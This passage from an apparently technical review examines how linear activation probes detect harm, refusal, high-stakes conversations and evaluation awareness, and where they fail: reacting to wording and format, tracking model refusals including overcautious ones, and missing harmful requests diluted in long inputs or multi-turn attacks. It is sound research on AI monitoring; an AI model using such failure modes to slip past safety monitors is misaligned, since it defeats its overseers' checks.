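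Next, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites to change their sentence patterns as well, and accuracy rose to 83–100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the patterns of the harmful datasets.

That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test harmful requests in new wording. It covers harmful requests in their original wording, harmless requests with the same patterns, and harmless requests in new wording. The earlier results suggest that these probes label much unfamiliar text as harmless, regardless of its meaning. Such a probe would score well on harmless paraphrases even if it couldn't detect harmful content, but it would fail on harmful paraphrases.

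The replacements could also have introduced new cues. GPT-4o was instructed to use harmless words that looked or sounded like the originals, and was given the example of turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A probe might flag such an odd phrase because it resembles the original or because it is unlike anything in Alpaca, and neither reason has much to do with sentence patterns.

### Alarming words in harmless requests

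A simpler way to test the role of vocabulary is to use harmless requests that contain alarming words. XSTest, a set made for this purpose, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. For example, it pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?". Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts.

The same prompts can serve as training data. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest for four base models (models that have not yet had chat training). Each test used a prompt type absent from training, together with its unsafe counterpart. The probes' AUROC was 0.15–0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier. Activations therefore contain information about harm beyond the obvious words, and a probe can use it if the training pairs make those words uninformative.

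But this advantage over the text classifiers shrank to 0.03–0.20, depending on the model, when Tsatsos ran the probes on OR-Bench. This test used 1,319 harmless requests written to sound harmful, along with OR-Bench's toxic requests and 500 Alpaca instructions. The probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. An automated moderation step had judged these requests safe, so some may be borderline. Even so, the probes still reacted to how harmful a request sounds, despite being trained on carefully written pairs.

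### Word counts and length

A text-only classifier can measure how much of a probe's task a classifier could do using surface cues alone. The simplest kind, a bag-of-words classifier, counts the words in each text and ignores their order. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on counts of single words and short word sequences, using the same datasets they used for their probes. These classifiers were between 84% and 100% accurate, and usually above 95%.

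Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found an even closer match between words and labels in two datasets that researchers often use to score probes. One has 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment, and the other has harmful and harmless instructions for studying refusal.

| Information used | AUROC, testing or deployment | AUROC, harmful or harmless |
|---|---|---|
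| Word counts | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Length alone | 0.595 | 0.799 |

In the evaluation set, the most predictive words were "choice", "choices" and "would" for testing, and "write", "message" and "me" for deployment. The testing prompts were artificial multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts were real user requests, so the classifier could use these words to identify a prompt's source. When Noël shuffled the labels, AUROC fell to about 0.515, which shows that the classifier wasn't simply fitting noise.

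Length was a weak signal in the evaluation set but a fairly strong one in the refusal set, so anyone training a probe on data like this should match the two classes on length. That removes only one cue. In Devbunova's results, the standard probe still learned format after the lengths had been matched.

These baselines show that a high score on such a set cannot distinguish a probe that recognises the concept from one that recognises the vocabulary. Noël makes a similar point and adds that comparing the word classifier with the probes does not show which is the better detector, because the classifier was trained on the test set's labels and the probes on other prompts. The baselines also do not prove that a probe uses the same words or measures length, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways.

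Nayan and colleagues also trained a probe on the same evaluation set and found that its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above after they changed the format of the prompts. They took this as evidence of a representation that does not depend on format, but they had only added the same instructions before or after every prompt. All the words that had separated the two classes were still there, so a probe relying on those words could have scored just as well.

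Noël also tested directions that carry no information about evaluation. To make them, Noël took the 204 contrast pairs behind a published probe, randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as positive, and recomputed the difference of means. Noël scored both the published and scrambled probes by the largest distance of AUROC above or below 0.5 at any layer. The scrambled probes reached 70–116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published probe scored 0.190 and the scrambled probes averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt layout.

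Part of the reason is that the score takes the best of many layers and accepts either sign, which gives chance many opportunities. The two classes also differ in so many ways that even an arbitrary direction separates them somewhat. A probe's score should therefore be compared with the scores of scrambled probes, and not with 0.5. (Noël's main experiment, on how the choice of contrast prompts changes the direction, belongs to the next section.)

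### Refusal

Unlike format, wording and length, refusal depends on the model that reads the text. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, so when a source set combines blunt harmful requests with everyday instructions, the model refuses nearly all the positives and answers nearly all the negatives. The difference of means then reflects both the harm and the model's preparation to refuse, and a probe can separate the two classes perfectly by detecting either one.

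To tell them apart, one needs requests for which they disagree. The table gives typical examples, although models differ in which requests they refuse.

| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | "Give three tips for staying healthy" | "How can I kill a Python process?", if the model is overcautious |
| Harmful request | Instructions for making a toxin, requested through a story about two chatbots | A plain request for ways to get firearms illegally |

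Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such cases to study three chat models. They compared two token positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template (the fixed markers that end the user's turn and begin the assistant's). The template is the same for every request, but its last token comes just before the reply, where the model has to start either answering or refusing.

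At each position, Zhao and colleagues computed one average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They checked which average the other two kinds of request were closer to. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it refused were mostly closer to the harmless average. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, so requests were grouped by whether the model refused them.

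The difference of means at the end of the request therefore gave a direction for harmfulness, and the difference at the end of the template gave a direction for refusal. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. This alone doesn't establish that harmfulness and refusal are represented separately, because the directions come from different tokens and might differ for that reason.

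Zhao and colleagues found better evidence by adding a question to each request, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction to the activations tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If both directions had represented harm, both should have pushed the answer towards "Certainly".

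Later work also finds that the harm and refusal directions are distinct. *HARC* (2026) reports that the cosine between them varies by layer and that they diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the cosine between the harm direction and the change in activations that accompanies refusal was at most 0.10 at every layer.

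### Can a harm probe avoid refusal and still work?

Zhao and colleagues turned their result into a detector called Latent Guard. At every layer, it compares the activation at the end of a request with the average activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It correctly labelled 79–100% of harmless requests that the models had refused. Its accuracy on harmful requests that the models had answered was 94% for Llama 2, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. A detector can thus mislabel many individual requests even when their average activation falls on the correct side.

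Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested harm probes on 15 chat models with reworded requests, persuasive framing and jailbreak-style wrappers. Harm and refusal usually go together, so the researchers used requests on which two models behave differently to tell whether a probe detects harm or follows its own model's refusals.

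Let π_A be the AUROC with which A's probe predicts A's refusals on these requests, and π_B the same for B. They compute:

Π = π_A + π_B − 1

On these requests, model B answers whatever model A refuses. If both probes gave the same scores because they relied only on the text, those scores could not match both models' behaviour. A π_A of 0.7 would then come with a π_B of 0.3, and Π would be 0. If each probe matches its own model's behaviour, π_A and π_B are both above 0.5 and Π is positive. For comparison, using the probability that a model's reply would begin with a refusal gave a Π of 0.45–0.49.

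This test is more informative than checking whether a probe's scores correlate with refusals. Explicit requests are easier to recognise as harmful and easier to refuse, so even a detector with no access to the model will tend to give higher scores to the requests the model refuses. Mishra and colleagues found this with Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. After they controlled for the harm label and how many other models refused the request, an increase of one standard deviation in Llama Guard's score was still associated with 1.9 times the odds of refusal. For Latent Guard at the end of the request, the factor was 1.4.

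The results confirm that probes at the end of the request were largely independent of their own model's refusals, while probes at the end of the template followed them. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that if all the models prepare to refuse in the same way, a probe could detect that shared preparation without raising Π, so the test would miss it.

The position that mostly avoids refusal did not give especially good labels. A text-only classifier ranked harmful requests better than the original Latent Guard in all 15 models. The classifier used TF-IDF, which counts words but gives less weight to those that occur in many texts. Ordinary linear probes did better than Latent Guard, but only about as well as classifiers trained on the same examples using sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a small model made for comparing texts.

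Mishra and colleagues set the threshold for a probe at the end of the template so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused. The probe then caught 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the model's refusals. But the improvement tracked the model's decision to refuse, and part of it came from refusals that the refusal counter had missed because of their unusual wording.

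*When Benchmarks Lie* reports a similar pattern. The probe flagged 65% of HarmBench when it read the last token before the reply, and 43% when it read the last token of the user's message. For llmail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, it flagged 29% before the reply and 71% at the end of the message. Models refuse blunt harmful requests more readily than email attacks, so a refusal signal could explain the difference, though nobody has tested this on those data.

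If a probe tracks refusal, the labels it gives a stored corpus depend on what the model reading the texts tends to refuse. When the labels are used to filter out harmful texts, an overcautious model would lead to the removal of harmless questions about medicine or computer security, while harmful requests worded so that the model answers them would stay. Stored conversations give the probe a more direct cue, because the assistant's refusal may be part of the text. Refusals appeared among the top-ranked preference pairs in work described below.

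Someone labelling a corpus can choose which model to probe and at which token. Probing at the end of the user's text, before any template or reply, should reduce the influence of refusal. Using a base model may also help because it hasn't been trained to refuse, though it can still show traces of refusal. Neither choice stops the probe from picking up wording. Wang and colleagues' probes on base versions of three models caught only 33–47% of AdvBench, about the same as with the chat versions.

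### Checks before labelling a corpus

The easiest check is a text-only baseline. It should use the same training and test examples as the probe, because otherwise a difference in data could look like a difference in method. Tsatsos tried single words, word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and length alone. The character sequences worked best, so testing only single words may make a probe look better than it is. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the test set cannot show that the probe detects anything beyond the text's surface. The words with the largest weights in the baseline often reveal which cue separates the classes.

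A suspected cue can be tested on texts in which it disagrees with the label. For format, these are casually worded evaluations and ordinary requests laid out like a benchmark. For refusal, they are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. The error rate should be measured separately for each group, because a good average can hide a group in which the probe nearly always fails. Small groups are enough to reveal a severe failure. At the 94.5% error rate for Devbunova's reformatted prompts, a probe would be expected to mislabel about 19 of 20 texts. The texts should also come from a source that wasn't used to train the probe, since otherwise the probe may get the labels right by detecting the source.

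The change in a probe's score after a minimal rewrite measures how strongly the probe reacts to the concept or to a cue such as wording or format. One rewrite changes only the concept, as in a contrast pair, and another changes the cue but keeps the concept. In the two-feature model, changing a positive text's concept reading from 1 to −1 lowers its score by 2, while changing the cue from 3 to −3 lowers it by 18. This difference would reveal the probe's reliance on the cue even if every label stayed the same. A person should read the rewrites before they are scored, because a language model may leave in some of the original meaning or produce an odd phrase such as "lauder clothes".

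Hard negatives, which are negative texts that resemble positive ones, show how many false flags to expect. Suppose 5% of a million chats sound alarming but are harmless, and a probe flags 35% of them, in the middle of the range Tsatsos found. Those chats alone would produce 17,500 false flags. If only 2,000 chats are harmful, precision would be about 10% even if the probe caught them all and made no other mistakes.

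XSTest and OR-Bench are useful for a first test, but a particular corpus may contain different alarming phrases. Better hard negatives come from running the probe on a sample of the corpus, reading the highest-scoring texts and keeping the false flags. Some can go into the source set and the rest into a test set. They are best split by topic or origin, so that the test set does not contain near copies of the training texts.

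## How much do the labels depend on which contrast pairs were written?

Two people working from the same definition of a concept will write different contrast pairs, so their probes will probably have different directions. Noël measured how much the directions differ for evaluation awareness. The usual probe for this concept contrasts prompts that announce a test with prompts that describe ordinary use.

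### Thirty-six versions of one contrast

Noël wrote six wrappers, or framing paragraphs, telling a model that it was being evaluated, and six telling it that it was deployed in ordinary use. One evaluation wrapper describes a trial that human supervisors watch live. The deployment wrappers include a private everyday chat, a request from an app and one step of an agent's longer job. Combining each evaluation wrapper with each deployment wrapper gives 36 pairs. Noël put the wrappers around the same task texts and computed the difference-of-means direction for each pair in ten chat models.

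| Directions compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Same wrapper pair, different task texts | 0.9995 |
| Different wrapper pairs | 0.37 |

These figures come from mean pooling. With the last token alone, the cosines were 0.98 and 0.35, so the gap is not due only to the wrappers making up many of the averaged tokens.

Adding more task texts to the contrast pairs barely changes the direction. Both sides of a pair contain the same task text, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves the difference between the same two paragraphs every time. A single task text gave a direction with a cosine of 0.99 to the one from the full set. More tasks only measure this difference more precisely, and it may include privacy, formality or the type of product as well as evaluation.

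Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in direction to a component shared by all wrapper pairs, 39.9% to the evaluation wrapper and 31.5% to the deployment wrapper. The choice of negative examples therefore affects the probe almost as much as the choice of positive ones.

These shares also suggest that 0.37 is too high for source sets written separately, because some of the 36 pairs share a wrapper. Two different pairs chosen at random have a one in seven chance of sharing an evaluation wrapper and the same chance of sharing a deployment wrapper. Adding a seventh of 39.9% and a seventh of 31.5% to the common 27.3% gives 37.5%, which matches the observed average. By the same arithmetic, two pairs with neither wrapper in common would have a cosine of about 0.27.

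The individual texts matter much more in some other source sets. Noël repeated the single-text test on contrast pairs published by Archit Manek, whose questions vary in wording. The direction from one pair had a cosine of only 0.14 with the direction from the full set, although the directions from two halves of the set had a cosine of 0.93. Scherbakov and colleagues' probes also needed many stories before their directions became stable. A direction can become stable in this way and still depend on the instructions used to write the stories, since both halves of a set follow the same instructions.

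The choice of wrapper also changed whether probe scores for evaluation awareness rose or fell with model size, a question on which two published studies disagree. Noël kept the same evaluation wrapper, changed only the deployment wrapper, and got correlations between score and model size that ranged from +0.94 to −0.82. Across all 36 wrapper pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Each correlation is based on only four models, but the slopes were similar on separate halves of the test prompts, so the choice of prompts does not explain most of the variation.

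### Generalizability theory

Noël used generalizability theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to find out how many wrappers a fair comparison needs. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, introduce it with the example of an exam in which an examiner watches a medical student deal with a patient. The mark depends on the student and on which examiner, patient and case the student happened to get. The examiner, patient and case are sources of variation called facets. The average mark a student would get over all possible examiners, patients and cases is called the student's universe score.

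An examiner who takes five points off everyone lowers the marks but doesn't change the ranking. An examiner who favours confident students changes the ranking, because the effect differs from student to student. Statisticians call this an interaction between student and examiner. The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², counts only interactions with the student as error, so it suits rankings. The Phi coefficient also counts general strictness, so it suits absolute marks. Both run from 0 to 1.

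The method has two stages. Researchers first collect marks under several conditions of each facet and split the variance into components. They then use the components to predict how reliable a different design would be, such as one with more examiners and fewer cases. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes fixed facets, where only the conditions tested matter, from random facets, where those conditions represent a larger population. Wrappers are a random facet if the probe is meant to detect evaluation in general rather than the difference between two particular paragraphs.

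### Why more texts barely help

In Noël's analysis, the models take the place of the students, the wrapper pairs that of the examiners, and the items, the texts used with each wrapper pair, that of the exam questions. For k wrapper pairs and n blocks of items, the formula is:

Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw / k + σ²ₘᵢ / n + σ²ᵣ / kn)

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| σ²ₘ | Differences between models' average scores over all wrappers and items |
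| σ²ₘw | Changes in how models compare from one wrapper pair to another |
| σ²ₘᵢ | Changes in how models compare from one block of items to another |
| σ²ᵣ | Remaining variation, including noise |

Only 0.8% of the variance in scores came from stable differences between models. With one wrapper pair, which is current practice, Eρ² was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because adding items reduces the last two terms of the formula but not σ²ₘw. With k = 1 and unlimited items, the formula reduces to σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw), so a value of 0.021 means that σ²ₘw is about 47 times σ²ₘ. Unlimited wrapper pairs with the same items would raise Eρ² to 0.541.

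Noël recommends about nine wrapper pairs to reach the conventional target of 0.80, but nine is best read as an optimistic minimum. The recommendation assumes that models truly differ as much as their published scores do. Those scores span 0.102 across the four models, but the span was only 0.023 once Noël averaged over wrappers. With the differences Noël measured, adding wrapper pairs cannot reach 0.80 unless the number of items also grows. Measurements on a second model family, OLMo-2, gave a requirement of ten pairs. But when Noël treated evaluation and deployment wrappers as separate facets, the requirement rose to 56 evaluation wrappers.

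The variance estimates come from only four Qwen2.5 models. Two further families showed the same pattern, with single-wrapper coefficients of up to 0.263, so the size of the problem varies a lot. Noël also designed the wrappers to differ, and a more uniform set would have produced less variation. Noël responds that both published correlations with model size fall within the range the 36 pairs produced.

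Noël scores models, while labelling a corpus means scoring texts, so we can only infer that corpus labels also depend on the wrapper. The inference is reasonable because the labels depend on the direction, but the figure of nine does not apply to corpus labels.

The shares of direction variance give a rough estimate of how much averaging over several source sets could help. If the same shares held for another concept, the direction from one wrapper pair would have a cosine of 0.52 with the common part. Averaging three separately written pairs would raise the cosine to 0.73, and averaging nine would raise it to 0.88. Crossing three positive wrappers with three negative ones also gives nine pairs, but averaging them would raise it only to 0.73, because they contain just three wrappers of each type.

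### How many examples are enough?

A probe's ranking of test texts can stop improving after a small number of training examples. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) had four language models write between 10 and 590 training conversations for each of three concepts. The models' instructions described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The table gives AUROC for probes on Gemma-3-27B.

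| Concept | Average, 80 examples | Average, 590 examples | Range across the four writers, 590 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93–0.95 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86–0.91 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.71–0.93 |

The last column shows how the choice of contrast pairs affects the probes. Four models wrote examples from the same instructions, and for the third concept the resulting probes ranged from poor to good.

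Checkervarty attributes the difference in how much data concepts need to how much training on one kind of conversation helps with another. Whatever the concept, a probe needed only about 7 to 17 examples of each kind to reach half its eventual improvement on that kind. For high-stakes situations, training without any examples of the kind being tested still gave 95% of the improvement. For instruction-following, it gave about two thirds. Failures to follow instructions can take different forms, such as an unjustified refusal or an answer that contradicts a supplied document. A concept like this needs training examples of every kind of conversation that the corpus might contain.

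Before labelling anything, one can check how much the labels depend on the choice of contrast pairs by training a probe on one kind of generated conversation and testing it on the others. In Checkervarty's generated data, this test gave an AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations and 0.80 for instruction-following.

Adding more examples generated the same way can make a probe worse. When the instructions gave only the concept's definition and an example, the instruction-following probe trained on conversations generated by Llama-3.3-70B fell from an AUROC of 0.78 at 80 examples to 0.71 at 590. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that their probes got worse with too many model-written positives because they began to learn the writing model's style. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical. Extra negatives were safer. With 1 to 10 positives, using many negatives instead of an equal number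 raised AUROC by about 0.05 on both the spam and honesty tasks, though the gain almost vanished with 50 or more positives.

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) cut the training data much further for probes that identify a word's part of speech in the small model Pythia-410M.

| Share of training data | Median accuracy on held-out words |
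|---|---|
| All (about 177,000 words) | 82% |
| 1/4 | 80% |
| 1/16 | 77% |
| 1/64 (about 2,800 words) | 72% |

The loss of ten points is modest for such a large cut in data, but the probes' directions seem to have changed more. A measure of their alignment with the gradients of the model's training loss peaked at about three times its full-data value. Word-level grammar is very different from a concept such as harmfulness, so the table is weak evidence of how many chats a harm probe needs.

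The test sets in Checkervarty and in Tyagi and Heimersheim were half positive, so their results do not show how many examples are enough for a rare concept.

### Comparing two probes on the corpus

The ordinary cosine between two directions can mislead, because it gives equal weight to every dimension of activation space. Two probes may differ mostly in dimensions along which the corpus hardly varies, in which case they will score its texts almost identically. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a version that takes the data into account:

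MCS(u, v) = uᵀMv / (√(uᵀMu) · √(vᵀMv))

Here u and v are the two directions, and M is the covariance matrix of the activations in a chosen collection. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores, so the expression is the correlation between those scores. Computing it requires no labels, only scores from both probes on a sample of the corpus.

How much the labels depend on the choice of contrast pairs varies with the collection being labelled. In the two-feature model, the direction that mixes concept and cue has an ordinary cosine of 0.32 with the concept-only direction. The two directions' scores correlate at 0.74 on the source set, where cue and concept occur together, but at only 0.15 on the corpus, where they do not.

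Ying and colleagues used the measure to predict how well a probe would work on a new dataset. They compared each probe with a reference probe trained on that dataset, using 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and standard language tasks. A linear fit on the similarity between the two probes explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in all eight combinations of model, layer and subject. With ordinary cosine similarity, a linear fit explained as little as 6%. The measure's fit was weaker for difference-of-means probes (79%) and in a simulation with unequal class sizes (84%).

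The reference probe needs labelled examples from the new dataset. Without them, the measure can only show whether two probes rank the texts alike, which still helps in deciding how many source sets to write. If r is the average correlation between the scores of separately trained probes, averaging the standardised scores of k probes gives a ranking with a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). A reliability of 0.80 requires k to be at least 4(1 − r) / r, which is four probes when r is 0.5.

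### Agreement among flagged texts

Two probes' scores can be highly correlated across the whole corpus even though the probes flag very different texts. Suppose the scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, and each probe flags its top 1%. Each probe would flag only about 54% of the texts the other flags. With a correlation of 0.5, the overlap would be about 13%.

A direct test is to have different people or models each write a set of contrast pairs from the same definition, without seeing each other's examples. The sets should vary in topic, format and length, in both their positives and their negatives. The tester trains one probe on each set and uses every probe to score the same large random sample of the corpus. Each probe's threshold is set to flag the same share of the sample, so that differences in threshold aren't mistaken for differences in the probes'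 directions.

Suppose two probes label 10,000 texts as follows:

| | Probe B: yes | Probe B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Probe A: yes | 40 | 60 |
| Probe A: no | 60 | 9,840 |

The two probes agree on 98.8% of the texts, but nearly all of these are texts that neither probe flags. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (2025) describes the same problem with rare medical findings and recommends measuring agreement separately for each category. The proportion of positive agreement is twice the number of texts that both probes flag, divided by the two probes' total number of flags. Here it is 80 / 200, or 40%.

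Cohen's kappa, a common alternative that corrects for chance agreement, is 0.39 here. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (2024) notes that critics consider kappa too conservative for rare categories, so it is safer to report the four counts as well.

If both probes are supposed to apply the same definition, every disagreement is an error by one of them. They disagree on 120 texts, so at least one probe has made 60 or more errors while flagging only 100 texts. Reading a few dozen disputed texts is a quick way to find out what the probes respond to.

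Agreement is much weaker evidence, because the source sets may all contain the same cue. If different writers are asked for harmful requests, they may all write blunt ones full of alarming words, and probes trained on any of these sets would then flag the same harmless questions. Probes that read the same model at the same token may also all detect the model's tendency to refuse. In the two-feature model, probes trained on any number of source sets with the same cue would have the same direction and agree perfectly, but their labels would be right half the time.

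A better test is to make the source sets differ in a suspected cue on purpose, for example by making the positives longer than the negatives in one set and shorter in the other. If the two probes still flag the same texts, the labels probably don't depend much on length. If the cue were as strong as in the two-feature model, reversing it in one set would change the correlation between the two probes' scores on the corpus from 1 to −0.96. Averaging the two probes' directions would then cancel the cue and leave the concept.

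## How well do probes carry over to real conversations and long inputs?

Two probes can agree and both be wrong, so a more direct test is to train a probe on one kind of text and measure its errors on labelled text of another kind. McKenzie and colleagues report an encouraging result for probes that detect high-stakes conversations, where a model's reply could lead to serious real-world harm.

### From synthetic messages to real conversations

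GPT-4o wrote the source set of about 8,000 messages in pairs. Each pair started from a topic, a type of user and a reason why the stakes might be high, such as permanent harm. In one pair, a teacher and her class discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, while another teacher's class is losing interest in composting. GPT-4o made the two messages in each pair as similar as it could. The messages varied in tone, length (about 20 to 200 words) and language (English, French, German or Hindi). Within this synthetic data, a probe trained on only one language, tone or length did about as well on the others.

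McKenzie and colleagues tested probes on texts from six existing collections, using GPT-4o to rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10. They dropped texts rated 4 to 7 and those whose ratings were uncertain, then balanced each collection so that half its texts were high-stakes.

| Test set | Texts | Average tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, chats with an assistant | 2,984 | 276 | AUROC of 0.95 |
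| Aya Redteaming, prompts meant to draw out harmful replies | 1,513 | 23 | AUROC of 0.90 |
| ToolACE, synthetic chats involving software tools | 734 | 804 | Many high-stakes texts missed |
| MT Samples, medical reports | 604 | 785 | The only set where recall was not low at a 1% false positive rate |
| Mental Health, social media posts | 540 | 170 | Many false flags on short posts; worse than nearly all the language models tested |
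| MTS Dialog, talks between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 | Poor calibration |

The probe's average AUROC was 0.916, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. The drop is real but modest for such a large change in the texts. Probes on two smaller models averaged 0.887 and 0.913, so running a smaller model over a stored corpus can save compute without making the ranking much worse. A word-count classifier trained on the same messages did much worse, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary. But it still reacted to single words. For example, it rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

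GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probe may have learned to predict what GPT-4o labels as high stakes. To check this, the researchers labelled 20 texts from each set themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o on 87% and with each other on 78%. Agreement was lowest on Aya Redteaming, at 75% with GPT-4o and 58% with each other, partly because many of its prompts require knowledge of a particular culture.

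The probes' results look less impressive at a fixed threshold than when measured by AUROC. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes texts, and the best language model caught 55%. If 5% of a million chats were high-stakes, a probe with these rates would flag 21,500 correctly, flag 9,500 wrongly and miss 28,500, for a precision of 69%. If only 0.2% were high-stakes, precision would be 8%. Both precision figures are probably optimistic for a corpus, which also contains the borderline texts that the test sets left out. Finding the threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate also requires labelled negatives from the corpus. Cutting at a probability of 0.5 would not be a safe substitute, because the probes mostly underestimated the stakes.

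In a summary of the study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the target data raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that adding 256 raised it above 0.97. Half of these examples were positive (high-stakes). For a concept found in 0.2% of a corpus, someone would have to read about 8,000 random texts to find the 16 positives for the smaller set. Reading the texts that a first probe scores highest would be quicker, but it would mostly find positives that the probe can already detect.

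### Why long inputs break some pooling rules

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's chat model. Their roughly 3,200 training examples were nearly all short. They tested the probes on inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which they made by adding whole code repositories to a request. In the attack set, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

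The arithmetic of mean pooling explains why this is hard. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 4, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a text of n tokens, the pooled score is:

−1 + 5 × (50 / n)

The score falls below 0 once the text is longer than 250 tokens. At 900,000 tokens it is −0.9997, and a harmless text scores −1. Lowering the threshold cannot help in practice, because the scores of ordinary long texts vary by far more than this 0.0003 difference.

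Attention pooling learns which tokens to weight heavily. In its simplest form, it uses two learned vectors, *q* for the weights and *v* for the scores:

score = Σ exp(q · aⱼ)(v · aⱼ) / Σ exp(q · aⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the activation of token j, and both sums run over all the tokens. The weights always add up to 1, so the other tokens in a long text can together outweigh a short request. Suppose each harmful token gets e⁵ (about 148) times the weight of any other token. The request then has 98% of the total weight in a text of 200 tokens, but only 0.8% in a text of 900,000. Training only on short texts doesn't push the probe to learn a larger ratio, because 98% is already enough to classify them.

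Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, because adding harmless tokens can never lower the highest score, but the added tokens can raise it. Suppose the threshold is set so that 1% of harmless 200-token texts have at least one token above it. If token scores are independent, the share of harmless texts flagged at a length of n tokens is 1 − 0.99^(n/200).

| Length of text | Harmful text, mean pooling | Harmful text, attention pooling | Harmless texts flagged, maximum |
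|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.25 | 3.90 | 1% |
| 10,000 tokens | −0.98 | 1.14 | 39% |
| 900,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.96 | nearly 100% |

Tokens in real texts are not independent, so false flags should rise more slowly with length than they would for independent tokens, but they still rise. To keep the false-flag rate at 1%, the threshold for the maximum token score would have to rise with length. If harmless token scores were normally distributed, the threshold would rise from 3.9 standard deviations above their mean at 200 tokens to 5.6 at 900,000.

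### The measured errors

Kramár and colleagues chose every threshold on short data. The results follow the arithmetic closely.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Random short traffic flagged | Random long traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
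| Maximum in training and use | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked for a verdict | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the probe with attention pooling missed seven in eight long attacks and flagged none of the random long traffic, so anyone who checked only the false positive rate would have found no errors. These figures contradict their statement that attention pooling triggers too often on long inputs.

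Taking the maximum had the reverse problem, and its rate of false flags depended heavily on the number of learned scoring directions. The probe in the fourth row adds up the maxima of several such directions, and a version with 20 of them flagged 82% of random long traffic but only 1.1% of short traffic. A separate threshold for long inputs might have made some of these probes usable, but error rates at a single threshold are not enough to tell.

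The window method takes a weighted average of the probe's scores over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. One odd token in a repository has less effect on such an average, while a harmful request usually fills several windows. Adding long inputs to the training set worked about as well, but training then took 22 times as much compute.

Conversations with several turns were hard to classify even when they were not very long. In the synthetic multi-turn attacks, the malicious purpose emerged gradually. Mean pooling missed 63% of these attacks, and the window method missed 26%. A linear probe that took the maximum of a moving average missed only 5%, but it also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

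Few stored chats come anywhere near 900,000 tokens. On texts averaging up to about 800 tokens, McKenzie and colleagues found that mean and attention pooling were among the best rules, and that taking the maximum did worse on most of their datasets. But their probes measured the stakes of a conversation, which often depend on the whole of it, while a harmful request can occupy one sentence. Even in short texts, they found that a request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

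These results are a reason to check errors separately for short, medium and long texts when a corpus has mixed lengths. Splitting long documents into pieces as long as the training texts would prevent dilution, but flagging a document whenever any piece scores above the threshold is maximum pooling again. If each piece had a 1% false positive rate and errors were independent, a harmless document of 50 pieces would have a 39% chance of being flagged. Keeping the score of each token also helps. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses these scores to draw heatmaps, which show whether one passage or the whole text produced the label.

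### Sending uncertain texts to a language model

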